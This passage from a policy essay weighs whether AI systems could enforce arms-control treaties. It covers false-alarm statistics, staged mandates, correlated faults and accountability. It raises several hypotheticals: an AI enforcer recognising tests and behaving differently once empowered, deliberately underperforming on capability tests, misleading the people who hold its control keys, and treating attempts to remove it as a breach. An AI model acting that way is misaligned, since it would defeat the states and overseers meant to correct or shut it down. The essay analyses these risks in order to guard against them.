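Even with two such systems, about one alarm in eleven would be false. A provisional measure at step 4 should therefore do little damage if it is a mistake. For example, the system might suspend the licence for a group of chips for 48 hours while a committee examined the evidence.

The treaty would have to specify what happens if the committee cannot agree. If the suspension continued until a majority cancelled it, a divided committee could turn a false alarm into a lasting penalty. A safer rule would end the suspension after 48 hours unless the committee extended it, although a guilty state's allies could then block the extension.

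The "snapback" of UN sanctions in the 2015 Iran deal is a partial precedent, but a government had to start it with a complaint. An AI enforcer at step 4 could act without a complaint, a power no human inspectorate has had. This might help in a case like North Korea's in 1993, when the Security Council imposed no penalty.

Step 5 would make sense only where waiting for people would do more harm than the system's mistakes. Collecting the evidence for it would also take a long time. If reviewers examined 300 provisional measures and found every one justified, governments could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent were wrong, provided the reviewers had not deferred to the system. With about 11 alarms a year, as in the two-system example, reaching 300 would take about 28 years.

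## Where the comparison between inspectorates and AI enforcers fails

A staged mandate for an AI enforcer assumes that a good record at one step justifies more authority at the next. Inspectorates rarely gained authority that way, since shocks and bargains prompted most large changes. An AI system's record can also be less informative than an inspector's, and its mistakes can be harder to reverse.

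### What a clean record proves

The earlier estimate that about 300 faultless tests are needed to show a miss rate below 1 per cent follows from a general rule. A system with a true error rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of judging n test cases without a mistake. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives an upper limit on the error rate with 95 per cent confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had never seen a particular complication and might think they never would. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, uses it to set its number of test runs.

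For 3,000 error-free trials, the limit is:

3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1 per cent

Testers could then be 95 per cent confident that the system errs in fewer than one case in 1,000. A system that made 10,000 checks a year could still make up to about ten mistakes in that time.

The rule holds only if later cases resemble the trials, the trials are independent, and the system stays the same. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on statistical guarantees for AI agents, warns that such guarantees depend on assumptions that audits do not test. An AI enforcer could violate these assumptions in at least three ways.

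**Its developer could update it.** A new version may fail where the old one succeeded, so the 3,000 trials would no longer show how the system in use performs, though some of the old evidence may still count. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculated how much a self-driving car's winter record reveals about its safety in summer. In their example, which assumed 90 per cent confidence that summer was no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios were worth only about 120 summer ones. The car itself did not change, and they left software updates to future work.

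**Governments could adapt to it.** Suppose that in 60 of the 3,000 trials, a state hid a forbidden training run by splitting it among many small data centres. For that method alone, a perfect score shows only that the error rate is below about 5 per cent:

3 ÷ 60 = 5 per cent

A government that found a weakness could exploit it every time it cheated. The overall limit of 0.1 per cent would then be irrelevant, because it applies only to the mix of cases the testers used.

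**An AI enforcer could behave differently once it has power**, even after three million clean trials, because somebody might have tampered with it or it might have learned to recognise tests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that no finite assessment can rule out an attacker who waits until a system is certified before interfering with it.

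### More tests and a frozen system

The best reply is that testers can examine an AI system far more thoroughly than they can examine a human inspector, and can forbid any change to it until the next review. Human inspectors also change over time, and a government may bribe or threaten them after they pass their background checks.

Freezing an AI enforcer at one version solves the problem of updates, but the enforcer would fall behind as governments developed new ways to cheat. Its operators would then have to choose between an outdated system with a long record and a better one with a short record. They could run the new version without authority alongside the old one for a time and compare the two on the same cases.

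Testers can also keep inventing new kinds of cheating and mix staged cases with real ones after the system has gained authority. A system that cannot tell which cases are real has less opportunity to behave well only during tests. But staged cases become less convincing as the stakes rise. Testers can fake a suspicious satellite image fairly easily, but hardly an attempt by a major power to shut the enforcer down.

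Testing more often does not help if the tests are out of date. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), AI is advancing faster than the evaluations built to measure it.

Engineers already have methods for extending trust in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that regulators need only enough evidence to trust a new aircraft type for, say, its first six months, when few are flying. A safe record in those months helps justify a larger fleet for the next six.

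Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculated how much confidence in future safety a record of safe operation can justify. This depends heavily on how confident people were at the start that the system had no dangerous fault. The table applies their results to an enforcer that has made 1,000 decisions without a mistake.

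| Initial confidence that the system has no fault | Further decisions with 95 per cent confidence of no mistake |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 200 |
| 82 per cent | 1,000 |
| 92 per cent | 5,000 |
| 93 per cent | 10,000 |

The method suits a staged mandate because it limits each extension. But Bishop and colleagues think that substantial initial confidence that a system has no faults is plausible only for very simple systems, which excludes most machine-learning systems. Their model also applies only while the system and its use stay the same, and a single accident destroys the confidence built up until then.

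Doubts about the tests themselves can matter more than the results. Strigini (2025) gives the example of a system with a claimed failure rate of one in 10 million. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the argument for that figure is wrong and the true rate is one in 100:

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

The expected failure rate is then about one in 1,000, ten thousand times the claimed rate. For an AI enforcer, the comparable doubt is whether good behaviour in tests predicts good behaviour once it has power. Repeating the same tests would not remove that doubt.

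Evidence on current AI agents is also a reason for caution. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models released over about two years. They measured whether the models gave consistent results, handled small changes to a task and predicted their own likely failures. Reliability improved much less than accuracy. AI has advanced since then, so the results are weak evidence about the newest systems, but they show that greater ability does not automatically bring reliability.

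### No precedent for automatic penalties

Inspectorates have never had the power to punish a state, so their history contains no direct precedent for the last two steps of the staged mandate, in which an AI system would start a provisional measure or act alone.

A supporter could reply that every new power lacks a precedent at first. Until 2018, OPCW staff had no general authority to name those responsible for a chemical attack in Syria. Automatic action is also common outside diplomacy. Many self-driving vehicles have a separate safety monitor that can brake when it detects a hazard, because waiting for a person would take too long.

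The comparison with a safety monitor is only partly convincing. A vehicle's owner wants it to brake before a collision, whereas a government that is breaking a treaty does not want the penalty to work. The government will challenge the finding, look for ways around the penalty and perhaps retaliate.

A larger difficulty is that governments withheld the power to punish mainly for political reasons, not because inspectors made errors. Even when the evidence was sound, as in the North Korean case of 1993, governments wanted to weigh it against their alliances and the risk of war. More accurate inspectors would not have removed those concerns, so an AI system could pass every test and still not receive the power to punish.

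The closest precedent for automatic penalties is the snapback of sanctions on Iran. The participants wrote it into the 2015 deal at the start, in exchange for sanctions relief, rather than granting it later as a reward for good inspections. If states ever accept automatic penalties, they may be more likely to do so in a similar bargain than by expanding an enforcer's authority step by step.

### Whether states could remove an enforcer

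North Korea and Iran could shut inspectors out because the inspectors had no way to resist. An AI enforcer with control over something a country needs would be in a much stronger position. If a country's AI chips ran only with licences that the enforcer renewed each month, its hospitals, banks and armed forces could lose their computing power within weeks of leaving the treaty. The enforcer might even treat the attempt to remove it as a breach.

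Human inspectorates usually have the reverse problem. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) assesses six models of AI governance, including the IAEA, against standards from political theory. It finds the IAEA's power to correct violations "strained", partly because a state can leave the NPT on 90 days' notice. Coercive power would make it harder for states to escape, but also harder to stop an enforcer that was mistaken or hostile.

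One reply is to have the enforcer's authority expire unless governments renew it, much as the INF Treaty's inspections ended on a date set in advance. Hardware might apply such limits too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposed chip with a usage allowance that falls with each authorised calculation, so the allowance would need regular renewal.

What happens when the enforcer's mandate expires matters more than the expiry date. If chips stop working, governments will feel pressure to renew the mandate even if they no longer trust the enforcer. If chips keep working, governments can safely let the mandate lapse, but a cheater can also escape enforcement by blocking renewal. Letting chips keep working is better for a new and poorly understood system, because if that rule fails, states are left roughly where they were before the treaty.

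Governments could also divide control of the enforcer. For example, five governments might each hold a digital key, with three keys needed to renew the mandate every 90 days. No single government could then keep the enforcer running or switch it off. The treaty could also divide the work, so that the AI system identifies a breach, a committee authorises the response and a separate authority carries it out.

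These protections are quite strong against an ordinary malfunction but would be weaker against a very capable system that could mislead the people who hold the keys or gain access to the hardware that applies the limits. Divided control also brings back some of the political deadlock that an automatic enforcer was supposed to avoid. States cannot make an enforcer easy for its victims to remove without also giving cheaters a way to obstruct it, because states may disagree at the time about whether the target is a victim or a cheater.

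### What inspectors can measure

Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium and compare the result with a fixed significant quantity. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 by measuring neutrons from the missiles' warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that experts on both sides can check such physical measurements, but that there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI in advance.

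Inspectors can weigh nuclear material, but they cannot directly measure an AI system's ability to help with a cyberattack. They can ask the system to attempt one in a test, and success would show that it has the ability. Failure is much weaker evidence, because the testers may have prompted the system badly or it may have deliberately underperformed. Rost adds that inspectors may struggle to judge an AI system more capable than they are, a problem they do not have when examining a centrifuge.

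Intentions are hard to observe in both fields, so nuclear inspectors track material. The AI equivalent would be to track chips and data centres. Ansari notes that large training runs need a lot of electricity, that governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and that a count of computing operations gives a rough measure of an AI system's capability.

A power meter can show that a data centre is busy, but cannot by itself distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software that also analyses network traffic and processor activity has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work. Ansari finds that the tools treaties need most are the least mature. By one estimate he cites, meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into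 wide use.

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about verifying data centres, even assuming that developers could train large models across many small sites. But they expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of serious work, because the devices move around and armed forces want to keep their software secret.

Because of these physical traces, the objection does not hold for some treaties, especially those that limit how much computing a country uses for AI. Enforcing rules about what a model can do would still require testing the model itself. An AI enforcer of a nuclear or chemical treaty could avoid this problem altogether, because it would judge physical evidence.

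But every AI enforcer raises a second measurement problem, which is how to judge the enforcer itself. Chip meters could show how much computing it used and whether its operators had run an unapproved copy, but not whether it would use its authority properly.

### Copies with the same faults

Copies of one AI system will tend to make the same mistake when they see the same evidence, whereas human inspectors may notice different things because their training and experience differ. A government that discovered how to fool one copy could fool all of them, at every site on the same day.

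Using systems from different developers may help less than it seems. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that models from rival companies failed the same routine office tasks in the same way. Toloka sells data and testing services to AI developers, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the earlier concern about models trained on similar data.

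Even a modest overlap would matter. In the earlier example of 10,000 checks a year, two systems that each wrongly flagged 1 per cent of compliant cases would agree on only about one false alarm a year if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose instead that a tenth of each system's false alarms come from a fault they share:

Shared false alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 10

Coincidental false alarms: 9,990 × 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.8

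The pair would then raise about 11 false alarms and 9.8 correct ones a year, so fewer than half of its alarms would be correct, compared with about nine in ten if the mistakes were unrelated.

The better reply is to combine different kinds of evidence, because a seal, a radiation detector and a language model are unlikely to fail for the same reason. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) similarly argues that robot safety checks tend to fail together when they depend on one language model, and that adding a check based on a separate model of the robot's movements makes the risk of joint failure easier to estimate.

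Human inspectors are not fully independent of one another either. Before 1991, they all worked under rules that directed them to declared sites, and they all missed Iraq's secret programme. One advantage of shared software is that engineers who find a fault can correct every copy at once. But the correction creates a new version, whose track record has to start largely afresh.

### Who answers for a mistake

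If an inspector wrongly accuses a state, its government can protest, question the inspector's superiors and refuse to admit that person again. The inspectorate may discipline or dismiss the inspector. None of these measures works on software, because it has no career that they could damage. An AI system can explain its finding, but the explanation may not describe what led to the result.

Legal responsibility is fairly simple for AI agents that serve a single government, because that government would remain responsible for them. *Treaty-Following AI* bases this conclusion on an updated reading of the international rules on state responsibility, and describes legal personhood for the agents as unnecessary and possibly counterproductive.

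No single state is responsible for an AI enforcer that serves all members of a treaty. The treaty would have to specify who approves each version of the system, who can overrule it and who pays compensation when it wrongly shuts down a data centre. Naming an official is not enough, because one who lacks the time or information to challenge the system, and approves every recommendation within a minute, can be blamed for its decisions but has very little control over them.

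Human inspectorates also rely more on institutions than on personal responsibility. Rost rates the IAEA's accountability as "strong" because the agency gathers evidence that others can check, reports to a Board that can question it, and can trigger consequences through the Security Council. An AI enforcer could operate within a similar structure if governments could examine the evidence and reproduce its findings.

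Legitimacy is a harder problem, because it requires reasons that the people subject to a decision can understand and assess. Rost finds that both legitimacy and people's ability to challenge those with power over them are under strain in most of the arrangements he examined. His ratings are one researcher's judgements, but the concern is reasonable for any system whose supervisors cannot follow its reasoning.

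It also matters who would build the enforcer, because the strongest AI models come from the United States and China. Stanford HAI reports that the gap between the two countries' best models has almost closed, so each might be able to check a system that the other helped to build. Most other countries would have to accept penalties from a machine they could not test independently. Many governments could then complain of unequal rules, as India did about nuclear inspection in the 1950s.

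Governments could reduce this inequality by sharing the test results, funding independent laboratories and allowing appeals to a human tribunal. Appeals would improve legitimacy but would also return the final decision to people appointed by governments. For most penalties this is acceptable, since few violations are so urgent that the penalty must become permanent before a tribunal can hear the case.

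### What remains of the comparison

The history of inspectorates is mainly evidence about how governments behave, and governments would still decide how much authority an AI system received. They would want something in return, try to protect unrelated secrets, and sometimes refuse or withdraw. The lessons about bargaining therefore apply to AI inspectors as well as human ones.

The comparison also holds reasonably well for sorting evidence and measuring quantities. Testers can create trials that resemble the real work, other instruments can confirm many of the results, and people can correct a mistake before it harms anyone. A good record on these tasks is a sound reason to give an AI system more of the same work.

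It is a weaker reason to let an AI system accuse a state. The OPCW shows that governments may accept an independent team's findings, but its investigators spend years on a case and publish their reasoning. An AI system's findings could deserve similar weight if human experts and rival governments could reach the same conclusion from the evidence.

The comparison offers little support for letting an AI system impose penalties. Years of accurate findings would show that the system can recognise a breach, but not that it would use coercive power safely or that states could take that power back. States would need separate evidence on both points before giving the system any such power.
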